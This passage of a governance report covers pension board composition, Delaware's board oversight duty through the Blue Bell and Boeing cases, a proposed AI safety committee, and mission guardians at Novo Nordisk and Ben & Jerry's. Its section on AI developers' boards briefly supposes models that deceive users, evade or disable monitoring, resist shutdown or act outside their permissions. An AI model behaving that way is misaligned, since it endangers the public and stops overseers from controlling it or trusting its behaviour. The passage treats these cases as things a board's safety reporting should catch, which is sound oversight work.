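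Some institutions combine short terms with a cap on total service. PSPP's *Board Terms of Reference* (2025), for a Canadian public-service pension plan, sets terms of up to three years and a maximum of 10 consecutive years. Australia's financial regulator has proposed a 12-year limit at the institutions it supervises, to improve board renewal. A cap ensures that a weak director eventually leaves, but one who stops paying attention in the second year could stay for many more.

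Boards can also lose experience faster than planned. The Department for Work and Pensions cited industry research in which 85% of British trustees said they might retire within three years. Staggered terms would do little to prevent these departures. Difficulty finding new trustees is already one reason schemes hand control to a single professional firm.

### Board composition and private equity returns

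The best-known evidence on whether it matters who sits on a pension board comes from a 2018 study by Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh in the *Journal of Finance*. They examined American public pension funds' investments in private equity, which they defined to include property and venture capital funds. Returns vary widely between private equity managers, so a poor choice is costly. Each private equity fund also has a known starting year, so the researchers could match each investment to the trustees on the board at the time.

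In slides from 2019, Andonov and colleagues describe a final sample of 13,559 investments that 212 pension funds made between 1990 and 2011. They used regressions to relate each investment's annual return, after fees, to the share of the board that each type of trustee held. They compared investments from the same starting year and adjusted for the size of the fund and the board. Some tests also limited the comparison to funds in the same state.

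The table shows how annual return changes when another type of trustee takes 10% of the board's seats from the baseline group, plan members who were appointed. On an average board, this is roughly one seat.

| Type of trustee | Change in annual return |
|---|---|
| Official appointed by another official | 0.9 percentage points lower |
| Official serving ex officio | 0.5 points lower |
| Plan member elected by other members | 0.2 to 0.4 points lower |
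| Appointed member of the public | No reliable difference |

These gaps are large for one seat. The average private equity fund in the 2016 draft returned 10.4% a year, so a 0.9-point difference would reduce that to 9.5%.

Boards with more officials put more money into funds based in their own state and into small funds with few other investors. These choices explained about half of the gap. For example, Ohio's public pension funds were almost the only investors in five funds run by a Cincinnati venture capital firm. Those five funds returned an average of −0.2% a year. For a pension fund with $10 billion in assets, an extra $100,000 in donations from the finance industry to the campaigns of politicians on its board was also associated with returns 0.24 percentage points lower.

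Andonov and colleagues collected biographies of 1,185 trustees at 46 of the largest funds and recorded who had worked in finance or related fields. Differences in experience explained the weaker returns of boards with many elected members, but not those of boards with many officials. Paul Silvester, a former Connecticut treasurer, had an MBA and a professional investment qualification and had worked as an investment banker, but he took bribes to steer pension money to certain private equity funds. The state put $27.5 million into one of these funds, which lost 34.4% a year.

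The study cannot prove that officials caused the lower returns, because nobody assigned seats at random. A state that gave politicians many seats in 1970 may also have had weaker investment staff or closer ties between business and government. Comparing funds within one state removes influences that all of them share, but not differences between, say, a teachers' fund and a police fund. The researchers had good evidence against one rival explanation, that poor returns led legislatures to change the boards. The pattern also held among funds whose boards had not changed, including 47 with the same structure since at least 1985.

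The results cover only private equity, which was one part of these funds' holdings, and they end in 2011. They also describe whole boards, so they do not show how any one official voted. A board with several officials may choose badly because of how its members bargain with each other. The researchers could not fully adjust for risk, but boards with more officials had more investments at both extremes of performance, which is hard to explain as caution.

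Despite these limitations, the study is a serious warning against giving seats to people with strong outside interests. A politician on a pension board can gain from a popular local investment long before anyone knows its return. An executive on a safety board could gain in the same way from an early product launch.

### Members or experts

The first argument for member trustees is legitimacy, since pension contributions are part of workers' pay and members of schemes with individual accounts bear the losses. Member trustees also know things that an outside professional may not, such as whether pensioners can understand their letters. When several large British schemes replaced their boards with a sole professional trustee, members complained to a parliamentary committee in 2023 that nobody was listening to them. The *Response by the Association of Member Nominated Trustees* argues for protecting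 trusteeship, but the association represents people who hold these seats. Most of this evidence is testimony, and none of it shows that schemes with member trustees pay better pensions.

The American results provide some harder evidence in favor of plan members as trustees. Appointed members of the public often came from finance, and 42% of those in the 2016 draft had experience in asset management. Yet boards with more of them did no better than boards with more appointed plan members. Boards with more elected members, who had less financial experience, had weaker returns. This suggests that how trustees are selected matters more than whether they belong to the plan, although appointed plan members may differ from elected ones in ways that the biographies did not show.

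In a 2025 British survey of pension schemes with individual accounts, 93% of those with a professional trustee reported that their board had good knowledge and skills for considering a diversified range of investments, compared with 43% of those without one. Supporters of expert boards can cite this gap, but part of it must reflect scheme size. More than 90% of master trusts have a professional trustee, compared with 10% of the smallest schemes, and large schemes generally report better governance. The Department for Work and Pensions noted that having a professional trustee made little difference in larger schemes but a positive difference in small ones. The figures are also based on schemes' ratings of their own boards' knowledge and don't measure results.

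The department also cited an Australian study in which industry-wide funds with a higher share of independent trustees had better financial outcomes. This is more direct evidence than a survey of trustees' knowledge, but well-run funds may be more willing to appoint independent trustees in the first place.

Professional trustees can have expertise but lack independence. Since June 2024, four firms have won more than half of the new professional appointments in British schemes that promise a fixed pension or have a section that does. In one survey, 13 of 18 firms also sold other services, such as administration. A firm that serves as sole trustee may have to decide whether to buy services from its own colleagues, and it may hope that the scheme's employer will recommend it elsewhere. The profession's voluntary code requires the firm to stay independent of the employer and to have at least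 two of its people make decisions together, but those people still work for the same firm.

A board can combine the two approaches. In Texas, members choose the shortlist for three seats and the governor picks from it, which gives members real influence over who becomes a trustee. Britain's National Employment Savings Trust, which serves hundreds of thousands of employers, consults a panel of members, but its trustees can disregard the panel's views.

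A safety board has no members to hold a vote, but the British rule that lets representative organisations nominate trustees offers a partial substitute. A company could let a patients' group or an engineering academy propose candidates, and have a separate committee check their skills and conflicts of interest. Somebody would still have to choose those organisations, and if managers did, they could favour groups unlikely to nominate a troublesome candidate.

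## The board's duty to oversee safety: Blue Bell and Boeing

Company directors have a weaker version of the pension trustee's duty to monitor. Directors of a Delaware corporation must try in good faith to have a reporting system for the company's central risks, and they must respond to its warnings. Lawyers call this the board oversight duty, or the Caremark duty after the 1996 case that established it. The early cases concerned kickbacks and money laundering. Since 2019 Delaware judges have also applied the duty in cases where a company's products killed people, so it is the closest thing in ordinary company law to a safety mandate. It binds every Delaware board, even if the company has no formal public mission.

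### From Caremark to Stone v. Ritter

Delaware's courts once expected very little oversight from directors. Shareholders of the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers argued that its directors should have known that employees were breaking antitrust law. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that directors with no cause for suspicion did not have to run "a corporate system of espionage".

Three decades later, shareholders sued the directors of Caremark International, a health care company whose employees had allegedly paid for referrals of Medicare and Medicaid patients, which federal law forbids. The two sides settled, and William Allen, chancellor of the Court of Chancery, had to decide whether to approve the terms. He read the 1963 decision narrowly. Directors need not know every detail of the business and may assume that employees are honest, but they must still satisfy themselves that accurate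 information will reach them in time to act on it. Allen also made liability hard to establish, since only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show that directors had not acted in good faith.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard ten years later in a case about AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions to the government as federal law required. Two men had persuaded more than forty people to invest in a sham project to build medical clinics overseas, and an AmSouth branch in Tennessee held the accounts and paid out the monthly "interest". At least one employee had suspected something in 2000. A federal agency later found that the bank's anti-money-laundering programme "lacked adequate board and management oversight".

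Two shareholders sued AmSouth's directors. They conceded that no warnings had reached the board, but argued that it had never set up proper monitoring. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the court upheld the dismissal of the suit in an opinion by Justice Holland, because AmSouth had compliance staff and its board received reports on their work, even though this system had failed.

The decision left two grounds for holding directors liable. The first, as quoted in Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable*, is that they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls". The second is that they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, including by knowingly ignoring its warnings.

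Bad judgement alone meets neither condition. If the directors of a bicycle maker read a report on a brake defect, question the engineers and wrongly decide that the repair can wait until spring, their mistake may be terrible, but they have done their job of overseeing. Even if they were grossly negligent, they would have breached only their duty of care, and Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for that, as AmSouth's did. No charter can excuse bad faith, which Holland treated as a breach of the duty of loyalty. To prove bad faith, a shareholder must show that the directors knew they had a duty to act and consciously disregarded it.

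This leniency protects directors from being judged in hindsight, but it also protects a board that holds the right meetings and reasons poorly in them.

A shareholder faces another obstacle before trial. The claim belongs to the company, so she must sue on its behalf in a derivative suit. She must first ask the board to sue, or show that it could not consider the request impartially. One way to show this is to allege specific facts suggesting that at least half the directors would probably be personally liable. The AmSouth shareholders failed at this stage, as most do.

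### Listeria at Blue Bell

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, is one of the largest ice cream makers in the United States. In early 2015, people fell ill with listeria, a bacterial infection, after eating its products, and three died. Blue Bell recalled all its products, closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. The recall brought the company close to bankruptcy, as Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019) recounts.

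Jack Marchand, a shareholder, obtained Blue Bell's board records and then sued its directors and two of its officers. VanHofwegen's *Marchand v. Barnhill* summarises the central allegation that managers received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, but the board's minutes for that year never mention them. The minutes showed that managers had given directors some favourable news about food safety. But the board had no committee responsible for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to pass on bad results.

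The directors replied that Blue Bell had followed federal food rules. It had safety manuals and paid for audits, and managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The trial judge accepted this as a reporting system. In June 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Chief Justice Leo Strine wrote that these facts showed what managers had done to comply with the law, but Marchand had alleged that the directors themselves made no effort to find out whether the food was safe.

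Strine called food safety "mission critical" for Blue Bell because the company made only ice cream and could survive only if customers trusted that it was safe to eat. A board overseeing a dozen product lines might reasonably leave some risks to managers, but Blue Bell's board could not leave them the main danger of its only product. Overseeing that danger would still have taken little work. If the directors had discussed food safety every quarter and required managers to report positive tests, Marchand would probably have lost, even if the outbreak had still happened.

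Marchand's case also depended on directors' personal ties. To sue without asking the board first, he had to cast doubt on the impartiality of enough directors, and the trial judge had found him one short. Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) covers this part of the ruling. The additional director was W. J. Rankin, a retired executive who owed his career to the chief executive's family. The family had also led a fund-raising effort that put Rankin's name on a building at a local college. The Supreme Court doubted that he could impartially decide whether to sue the chief executive.

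The court had to assume that Marchand's allegations were true because the directors had asked it to dismiss the case before trial. The parties later settled, so no judge found that the directors had acted in bad faith.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. In March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover. Regulators around the world grounded the plane after the second crash.

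Boeing's shareholders sued its directors and several executives. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery allowed the claim against the directors to go ahead and dismissed the claims against the executives. The board she described resembled Blue Bell's. No committee was specifically responsible for the safety of Boeing's planes, and the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. Directors did not discuss safety on a regular schedule, and managers raised it when they chose to, often in a report on production or sales. Employees had no channel for bringing design concerns to the board. The plaintiffs also alleged that directors had concentrated on rapid production, according to JD Supra.

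The shareholders also made an argument that was not needed in Marchand. They alleged that the directors knowingly failed to respond to the first crash, which was itself a warning. The board held its first call about the crash weeks later, and attendance was optional. Directors accepted the managers' assurances that the plane was safe, treated the crash largely as a problem for Boeing's reputation, and put off an internal investigation. The board waited until after the second crash to set up a committee to examine how Boeing designed and built its planes. Zurn held that the allegations were enough on both the lack of a system and the response to the warning.

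In their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors objected that she had reached this view on only a partial record. They said they were confident that the full record would support them, including complete transcripts of remarks by David Calhoun, the former lead director who was by then chief executive. Their objection has some merit, since Zurn too had to accept the plaintiffs' reasonable account of events at this stage. But neither side tested that account at trial. In November 2021 they agreed to settle for $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety experience and create an ombudsman for employees with safety concerns.

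In *Boeing*, Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas (2021) place the ruling in a series of Delaware cases that followed a "corporate trauma" over product safety. This pattern limits what other boards can learn from the cases. A company that has no reporting system but has not had an accident rarely faces such a suit, because there is no loss to recover and often nobody outside the company knows the system is missing.

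Zurn's dismissal of the claims against executives left open whether officers, who usually see warnings first, have a duty of oversight. A 2023 Delaware decision addressed this question in a case against David Fairhurst, the former head of human resources at McDonald's. Shareholders claimed that he had consciously ignored signs of sexual harassment at the company. Fairhurst argued that only directors have an oversight duty. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers have one too, generally limited to their own area, and that it includes reporting serious warnings upward. He later dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded with new policies and training. An executive who hides dangerous test results from the board could therefore be liable even if the directors are not.

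### Who receives the money

The families of the people who died received none of the $237.5 million and had to bring separate claims against Boeing. A derivative suit recovers the company's losses, so the money goes to the company, and its shareholders benefit only indirectly. Zurn acknowledged that the main victims were the passengers and their families. "While it may seem callous," she wrote, corporate law also recognises Boeing and its shareholders as victims, because the crashes cost them billions of dollars (quoted in Fortune, 2021).

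The directors' insurers paid Boeing the settlement, which was small next to the company's losses. An insured payment is a weak financial deterrent to a wealthy director. A settlement can still influence directors, who have reputations to protect and do not want their emails quoted in a judge's opinion.

A more important gap for a safety mandate is that the size of the claim depends on what the company lost, which may bear little relation to the harm it did to other people. If a chemical maker poisons a river and pays $2 million in fines, its shareholders can try to recover the $2 million from the directors, but not the losses of people downstream who never sued.

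### Access to the company's records

Marchand could point out what was missing from the board's minutes because he had read them. Delaware lets a shareholder inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. The shareholder must offer some credible basis for suspicion, such as a recall or a regulator's findings, but need not prove that anyone broke the law. Judges encourage shareholders to use this right before they sue, since the complaint must contain specific facts.

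Until 2025 the Court of Chancery could decide which records a shareholder needed. It often allowed only formal board materials, but it could order a company to hand over emails if those materials left out too much. Boeing gave its shareholders tens of thousands of documents, and Zurn used directors' messages as well as minutes to describe the weeks after the first crash.

Delaware's legislature narrowed this right in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21. A shareholder must now describe her purpose and the records she wants with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. The statute also lists what counts as books and records, which includes board and committee minutes, materials given to directors in connection with actions they took, annual financial statements and questionnaires on directors' independence, but not emails. To get other records, the shareholder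 normally has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those specific records are necessary. However, if a company kept no board minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

The change does less harm to a claim like Marchand's than to one about ignored warnings. A shareholder who alleges that a board never discussed safety can still get the minutes and show that they do not mention it. But suppose an engineer emailed three directors about a cracked valve and the board did nothing. The email is not part of the minutes, and on a literal reading it is not material for a board action either, because the board took none. The shareholder may never learn that the email exists unless the engineer or a regulator tells her.

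Boards still have a reason to keep good minutes. When board records did not mention safety, the judges in both *Marchand* and the Boeing case took that as a sign that directors had not discussed it.

### Applying the duty to an AI developer's board

No Delaware court has decided whether dangerous behaviour by an AI model is a "mission critical" risk. The comparison with Blue Bell is strong for a company that sells little except access to its models. A model that helped a customer make a weapon, or broke into other companies' computers during a test, could destroy the trust that the company's sales depend on.

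A defence lawyer would probably answer that food and aircraft makers work under detailed safety regulations, while AI developers have far fewer. This matters because Delaware judges have been reluctant to use the oversight duty to punish a board for misjudging business risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the housing market, because the shareholders were in effect complaining about bad investments. An AI developer's board could likewise describe the release of a risky model as a misjudged business risk. That argument would be weaker if the model's behaviour broke a law, or if managers failed to follow a company safety plan that a statute required them to follow.

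A reporting system that took Blue Bell's and Boeing's failures seriously would contain at least the following:

- **A responsible group of directors.** The full board or a committee has model safety in its written duties and discusses it on dates fixed in advance, so that managers do not decide when it comes up.
- **Test results before release.** Directors see what testers tried and how the model behaved, including attempts to deceive its users, evade monitoring or resist being shut down. They also see which planned tests the company skipped, and any objections from the people who ran the tests. The same rule applies before staff give a new model wide access to the company's own systems.
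- **Triggers for urgent reports.** Managers must tell directors within, say, 24 hours if a model acts outside its permissions, crosses a danger threshold the board has already set, or falls into the hands of thieves.
- **A regular count of incidents and near misses.** Staff use the same definitions each quarter, because otherwise directors can't tell whether a rise reflects worse behaviour or better detection.
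- **A direct line to directors.** Employees and outside testers can report a concern without going through the chief executive or the team that wants to release the model.
- **A record of the response.** The minutes show what the directors decided, who had to act and by what date, and a later meeting checks whether they did.

The thresholds deserve the most care. A factory can test a batch of ice cream for listeria and get a fairly clear answer, but a model may misbehave in 3 of 200 test runs, and engineers may disagree about whether it was confused or trying to get around a restriction. If the board decides beforehand that any attempt to disable monitoring must be reported to it, managers will find it harder to dismiss those three runs as minor.

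The law would require much less than this list. Suppose managers summarised the three runs as "passed with minor issues", and the board had never asked for more detail. If someone was later hurt and the company lost money, a shareholder could make an argument much like Marchand's. If instead a safety committee had read the full results, questioned the engineers and approved the release with a fix that did not work, its members would very probably escape liability, even though the public would have suffered the same harm.

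Shareholders of a public benefit corporation should be able to bring an ordinary oversight claim without holding the 2% minimum stake, which applies to suits over how directors balance profit against other interests. The person suing must still be a shareholder, which at a private AI company usually means an investor, a founder or an employee.

### A mandatory safety committee

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, want the law to require a specific body instead of waiting for judges to decide after an accident whether a board tried hard enough. They studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and concluded that the companies' unusual structures had not resolved the conflict between mission and profit. They cite the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024. They expected no federal law on AI safety soon, and the lawsuits they found against developers were about copyright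 and privacy.

They propose amending state corporate law to require AI start-ups to have an AI Safety Committee of the board. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety, drawn from universities, AI laboratories and other private organisations. The committee would oversee safety audits, consult experts inside and outside the company, recommend a compliance framework to the full board, and create a structure to hold managers to that framework. To help start-ups find candidates, the trade association for American venture capital firms could keep a public list of willing researchers.

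Fan and Nguyen model this on the audit, nominating and compensation committees of listed companies. They concede that listed companies have more money and that start-ups need theirs to build models, but they judge the cost acceptable given the danger. The companies they studied have raised billions of dollars and can afford it, but a firm of twelve people might struggle to, so a workable law would need a threshold based on, for example, computing power or spending.

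The precedent they cite is also weaker than they suggest. It is a Securities and Exchange Commission regulation that mainly requires companies to disclose whether they have these committees and whether the members are independent. The actual requirements come from other federal rules and the stock exchanges' listing standards. A state legislature that copied only the cited regulation would be requiring disclosure, which is cheaper and would at least tell investors which developers had no safety committee.

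Independence would be hard to secure. Fan and Nguyen describe venture capital as a world in which everyone knows everyone, and the same is true of AI safety research. Many qualified candidates have worked for a leading developer, hold its shares or hope for its research funding. A list kept by the investors' own trade association would do little to reassure outsiders. Rankin's place on Blue Bell's board shows that a director with no current job at a company can still feel indebted to its chief executive.

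The rest of the board can also overrule a committee that only makes recommendations. The proposed committee would study AI's risks and benefits "to the corporation" and serve the shareholders, so nobody would have a duty to stop a profitable release that endangered people outside the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power because it can halt a release. Anthropic's board also has a committee on safety and risk, and neither committee needed a new state law. A requirement would matter most for developers that would not otherwise create a committee, but they could try to avoid it by incorporating in another state, since the law of the state of incorporation generally governs a company's internal affairs.

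The requirement would still fix the fault in *Marchand*, because someone on every developer's board would be responsible for safety. It would help less when a committee meets regularly but misses the danger. Enron, for example, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, had an audit committee of outside directors. The committee's chairman, Robert Jaedicke, was an accounting professor and a former dean of Stanford's business school.

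## Mission guardians in other industries: the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Ben & Jerry's

Directors depend on whoever elects them, so founders who want their mission to outlast them can give the votes to a body bound to that mission. Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, has such an owner in the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Founders can also sell the company under a contract in which the buyer promises that an independent board will protect the mission. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's was sold on these terms in 2000.

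Both arrangements came under strain in late 2025. In November the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of the company's board. In December Ben & Jerry's, under a new parent company, introduced new rules for directors, and by late January its board had no independent members left.

Neither the Novo Nordisk Foundation nor the Ben & Jerry's board has a safety mandate. The foundation looks after a drug company's long-term business and funds science, while the board was meant to protect a brand and its progressive politics. Their disputes are evidence of how much power a guardian really has when an owner or a board disagrees with it, but they offer little evidence of how well a guardian would judge a dangerous product.

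### How an industrial foundation holds control

An industrial foundation is a non-profit body that controls a business. A founder permanently gives it shares in the company, and a charter sets out what it must do with them. The foundation has no owners or members, so nobody can buy it, and nobody can take over the company unless the foundation agrees to sell.

The foundation can control Novo Nordisk with a minority of the shares, because Danish companies can issue shares with different numbers of votes. Suppose a foundation holds 25 A shares with ten votes each, and outside investors hold 75 B shares with one vote each. The foundation then has 250 of the 325 votes, or 77%, with a quarter of the capital. Novo Nordisk works in much the same way. Its B shares trade on the stock exchange in Copenhagen, and the foundation owns the A shares through a holding company, Novo Holdings. The foundation's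 charter forbids it to sell the A shares.

The charter also requires the foundation to provide a stable basis for the business and research of the Novo companies, and to support scientific, humanitarian and social causes. The foundation's board chooses most of its own new members, but employees elect some. The Danish Business Authority supervises foundations that own businesses and checks that their boards follow the law and their charters. American purpose trusts have no such regulator. But the authority is unlikely to intervene when a foundation makes poor choices that comply with the law and its charter.

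Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his co-authors found that Danish companies owned by foundations tended to survive longer than others, borrow less and replace their managers less often. This does not prove that foundation ownership made the companies last. Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so the comparison excludes firms that failed in their first years. A founder willing to give away the shares may also have built a more cautious company from the start. Low turnover among managers could be a sign of patience, or of an owner who is slow to act when managers perform badly.

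### The dispute at Novo Nordisk

The Novo Nordisk Foundation acted promptly in 2025. Novo Nordisk was struggling in the market for weight-loss drugs against its American rival Eli Lilly and telehealth firms that sold cheaper copies of its products. The company had already replaced its chief executive that year. By February 2026 its shares had fallen 49% in twelve months, according to insider.gr's *Η Νovo Nordisk ενισχύει το Δ.Σ της με δυο βετεράνους της φαρμακοβιομηχανίας*.

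The board and the foundation agreed that the board needed new members but not on how many of the old ones should go. On 21 October 2025, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that their talks had failed. The directors had proposed adding a few people with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". The chair, Helge Lund, said the board had considered the foundation's voting majority and decided to let a shareholders' meeting settle the matter. Lund, the vice-chair and five independent directors would not stand for election.

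Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had once been Novo Nordisk's chief executive, criticised the old board's judgement, saying it had reacted too slowly to problems in the American market. The foundation could elect new directors without proving that anyone had breached a duty. Boeing's shareholders, by contrast, had to allege that directors had acted in bad faith, and even then they could only ask for money.

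The foundation and Novo Holdings put forward their own candidates, according to *Novo Nordisk calls extraordinary general meeting to elect new board members* (2025). The meeting took place online on 14 November, 24 days after the announcement. Novo Nordisk (2025) reported that shareholders elected Sørensen as chair, Cees de Jong as vice-chair, and two other directors. With its majority, the foundation could have elected all four even if every other shareholder had voted against them.

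Sørensen told the meeting that his tasks were to support the managers in their plans to regain the company's lead and to prepare the way for his successor. He promised to look after the interests of all shareholders, including the minority. The new board had nine members. Five were the new directors and Kasim Kutay, whom the company did not count as independent. Employees had elected the other four, who all kept their seats because the foundation's votes do not decide who fills them.

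Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which held 1.6% of Novo Nordisk, abstained on Sørensen's election in November and said before the annual meeting in March 2026 that it would abstain again. Chopping (2026) reported in *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman* that the fund cited concerns about the protection of shareholders. Sørensen planned to stay for two or three years. For the same meeting, the company nominated two people with long careers in the drug industry: Jan van de Winkel, who co-founded and runs the Danish biotechnology company Genmab, and Ramona Sequeira, a former executive of Takeda and Eli Lilly. It also confirmed the nomination of Helena Saxon, a former director of the Swedish drug company Sobi.

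The Norwegian fund had reason to worry, because the foundation's chair now has to judge his own work when the foundation evaluates the company's board. Minority shareholders can complain or sell, but they cannot outvote him. Combining the posts does give the foundation more direct knowledge of the company, so it relies less on what managers choose to report. A safety body that did the same would also be better informed, but it would lose much of its distance from the people it supervises.

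The foundation also used its power to make the company compete harder. Votes help a guardian pursue whatever goals it has, so a guardian that shares its company's commercial worries will use them for commercial ends. The foundation's charter supports that choice, because a failing company would not be a stable basis for any activity. A charter meant to slow down a dangerous product would need to include that purpose explicitly.

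### The agreement between Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978, and it became known for political campaigns as well as ice cream. In 2000 its board accepted an offer of $43.60 a share from the consumer goods company Unilever. Just Food valued the deal at $326 million. Unilever agreed to run the company separately from its other American ice cream business and to give it an independent board.

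The merger agreement, which Cohen later submitted to a court in *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022), created a board of eleven: the chief executive, seven independent directors, two directors chosen by a company called Meadowbrook Lane, and one chosen by Unilever. Directors serve one-year terms. Each year the independent directors name the candidates for their own seats, and Unilever, as the only shareholder, must elect them. Unilever may remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors request it in writing.

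The agreement then divides decisions between the board and the parent company:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Protecting and developing the social mission | The board has "primary responsibility" |
| New products, product standards, marketing content and use of the trademark | The chief executive, but a majority of the board can block anything it reasonably finds inconsistent with the brand's integrity |
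| Annual business plan | Both sides negotiate, and Unilever decides if they cannot agree |
| Hiring, paying and dismissing the chief executive | Unilever, after good-faith consultation with a committee of the board |
| Finance, operations and everything the agreement does not give to the board | Unilever |

These are substantial powers for people who own none of the company, but the board can act only through a chief executive whom Unilever pays and can dismiss. The board can veto the chief executive's actions but not what Unilever does with its own property. The agreement also requires every director to follow Unilever's code of business conduct.

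Enforcement was the weakest part of the agreement. The contract lets two named men, Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, acting together, enforce certain promises, such as keeping a living-wage policy and maintaining substantial operations in Vermont for at least five years. This is narrower than what Food Online (2000) reported at the time, which was that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. Individual directors can enforce the rules on appointing and removing directors. Neither right covers the clauses on the social mission and the brand, so the agreement leaves their enforcement to the companies that signed it, Ben & Jerry's and two companies on Unilever's side. If Unilever ignored the board, Ben & Jerry's would have to sue its own owner, and the agreement does not clearly state who could decide to sue on its behalf.

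Unilever's lawyers regarded the arrangement as permanent. Ronald Soiefer, then the company's chief counsel, said, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The directors quoted him in the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which they filed jointly with the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the charity that the company funds.

### Lawsuits over Israel, Gaza and Donald Trump

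The brief describes two decades in which the board used its authority, mostly on matters close to the product. The board stopped the closure of a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones. If this account, which is the directors' own, is accurate, Unilever tolerated a good deal of interference while the cost was modest.

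In 2021, Ben & Jerry's board voted to stop sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever supported the decision at first, but in June 2022 it announced that a third party would sell the ice cream in the West Bank. Ben & Jerry's argued in its *Complaint in Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc* (2022) that it had not agreed to this. Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, bought the local brand rights, and Fortune (2022) reported that Ben & Jerry's sued to block the sale as a breach of the merger agreement.

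The two sides settled that December. By the directors' account, Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority and work in good faith to protect the social mission. It also promised $5 million to organisations that the board's chair would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent, and $20 million to a company that supports Palestinian farmers. But Zinger kept the brand rights that the board had wanted to stop Unilever from selling.

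In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again, claiming that it had blocked donations to Jewish Voice for Peace and the Council on American-Islamic Relations and had stopped Ben & Jerry's from calling for a ceasefire in Gaza. Earlier that year Unilever's chief executive had told an interviewer that his company took no position on the war but that Ben & Jerry's had an independent board, and "sometimes they give their views" (Fortune, 2024). The directors later claimed that the head of Unilever's ice cream business had barred a post mentioning Donald Trump two days before his inauguration (Botros, 2025, *Ben & Jerry’s is accusing its parent company of censorship*).

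In March 2025 the directors accused Unilever of forcing out the chief executive, David Stever, for defending the social mission, according to Law360's *Ben & Jerry's Homemade, Inc. v. Unilever PLC. et al*. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said Stever had resigned voluntarily. Even by the directors' account, the agreement let Unilever dismiss him, so they had to argue that Unilever had not first consulted them in good faith. A board's right to be consulted does little to protect a chief executive who must choose between his employer and the board that guards the mission.

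### Term limits and the departure of the independent directors

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept 19.9% of the shares. Magnum became the parent of Ben & Jerry's. A week later, Ben & Jerry's (2025) announced that directors could serve for no more than nine years and that anyone already past that limit could not stand for re-election in 2026. It told two directors that day that they were ineligible, and said that three were ineligible in total.

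The third was the chair, Anuradha Mittal. She had joined the board in 2007 and led it since 2018, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry’s ousts board chair Mittal as it sets new term limits* (2025).

Reports differ on why Mittal lost her seat. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) attributes it to the term limit. RetailDetail's *Magnum ousts Ben & Jerry’s chair* (2025), which relies on the Financial Times, ties it instead to an investigation into conflicts of interest at the charitable Ben & Jerry's Foundation. It reports that Magnum told Mittal she was no longer suitable, and that the term limit removed only Daryn Dodson and Jennifer Henderson. The company's count of two directors notified that day and three in total fits RetailDetail's account better. The limit would have barred Mittal anyway, since she had served about 18 years.

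Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry’s Board Says More Directors Face Removal* (2025) reports that three other directors faced removal unless they completed training, accepted the new rules on eligibility and terms, and signed what the board called an "allegiance pledge" by 23 December. By 23 January, six of the board's eight members had gone, and the remaining two had ties to Magnum or Unilever.

Magnum presents all this as ordinary good governance. It says the nine-year limit matches its group-wide policy and the changes comply with the merger agreement. It also points to an audit that found "material deficiencies" in the charity's financial controls and its handling of conflicts of interest. Magnum offered to keep funding the charity if the trustees adopted a conflicts policy, term limits and other reforms, and said in December that they had declined. In September 2026 it accused Mittal of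 "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

Mittal and her colleagues describe the events as a purge. In a reply filed with the court, Ben & Jerry’s Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026), they argue that Unilever's litigation lawyers arranged the audit during the lawsuit, and that Mittal had wanted safeguards in place before she met an investigator Unilever had picked. In March 2026 she sued Unilever for defamation. According to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry’s Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026), her complaint alleges that the company threatened that, unless she resigned, it would tell the public she was leaving over financial misconduct.

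The two disputes are partly separate. Even if the charity had weak controls, Magnum may have broken its contract by using them as a reason to remove the chair of a different body.

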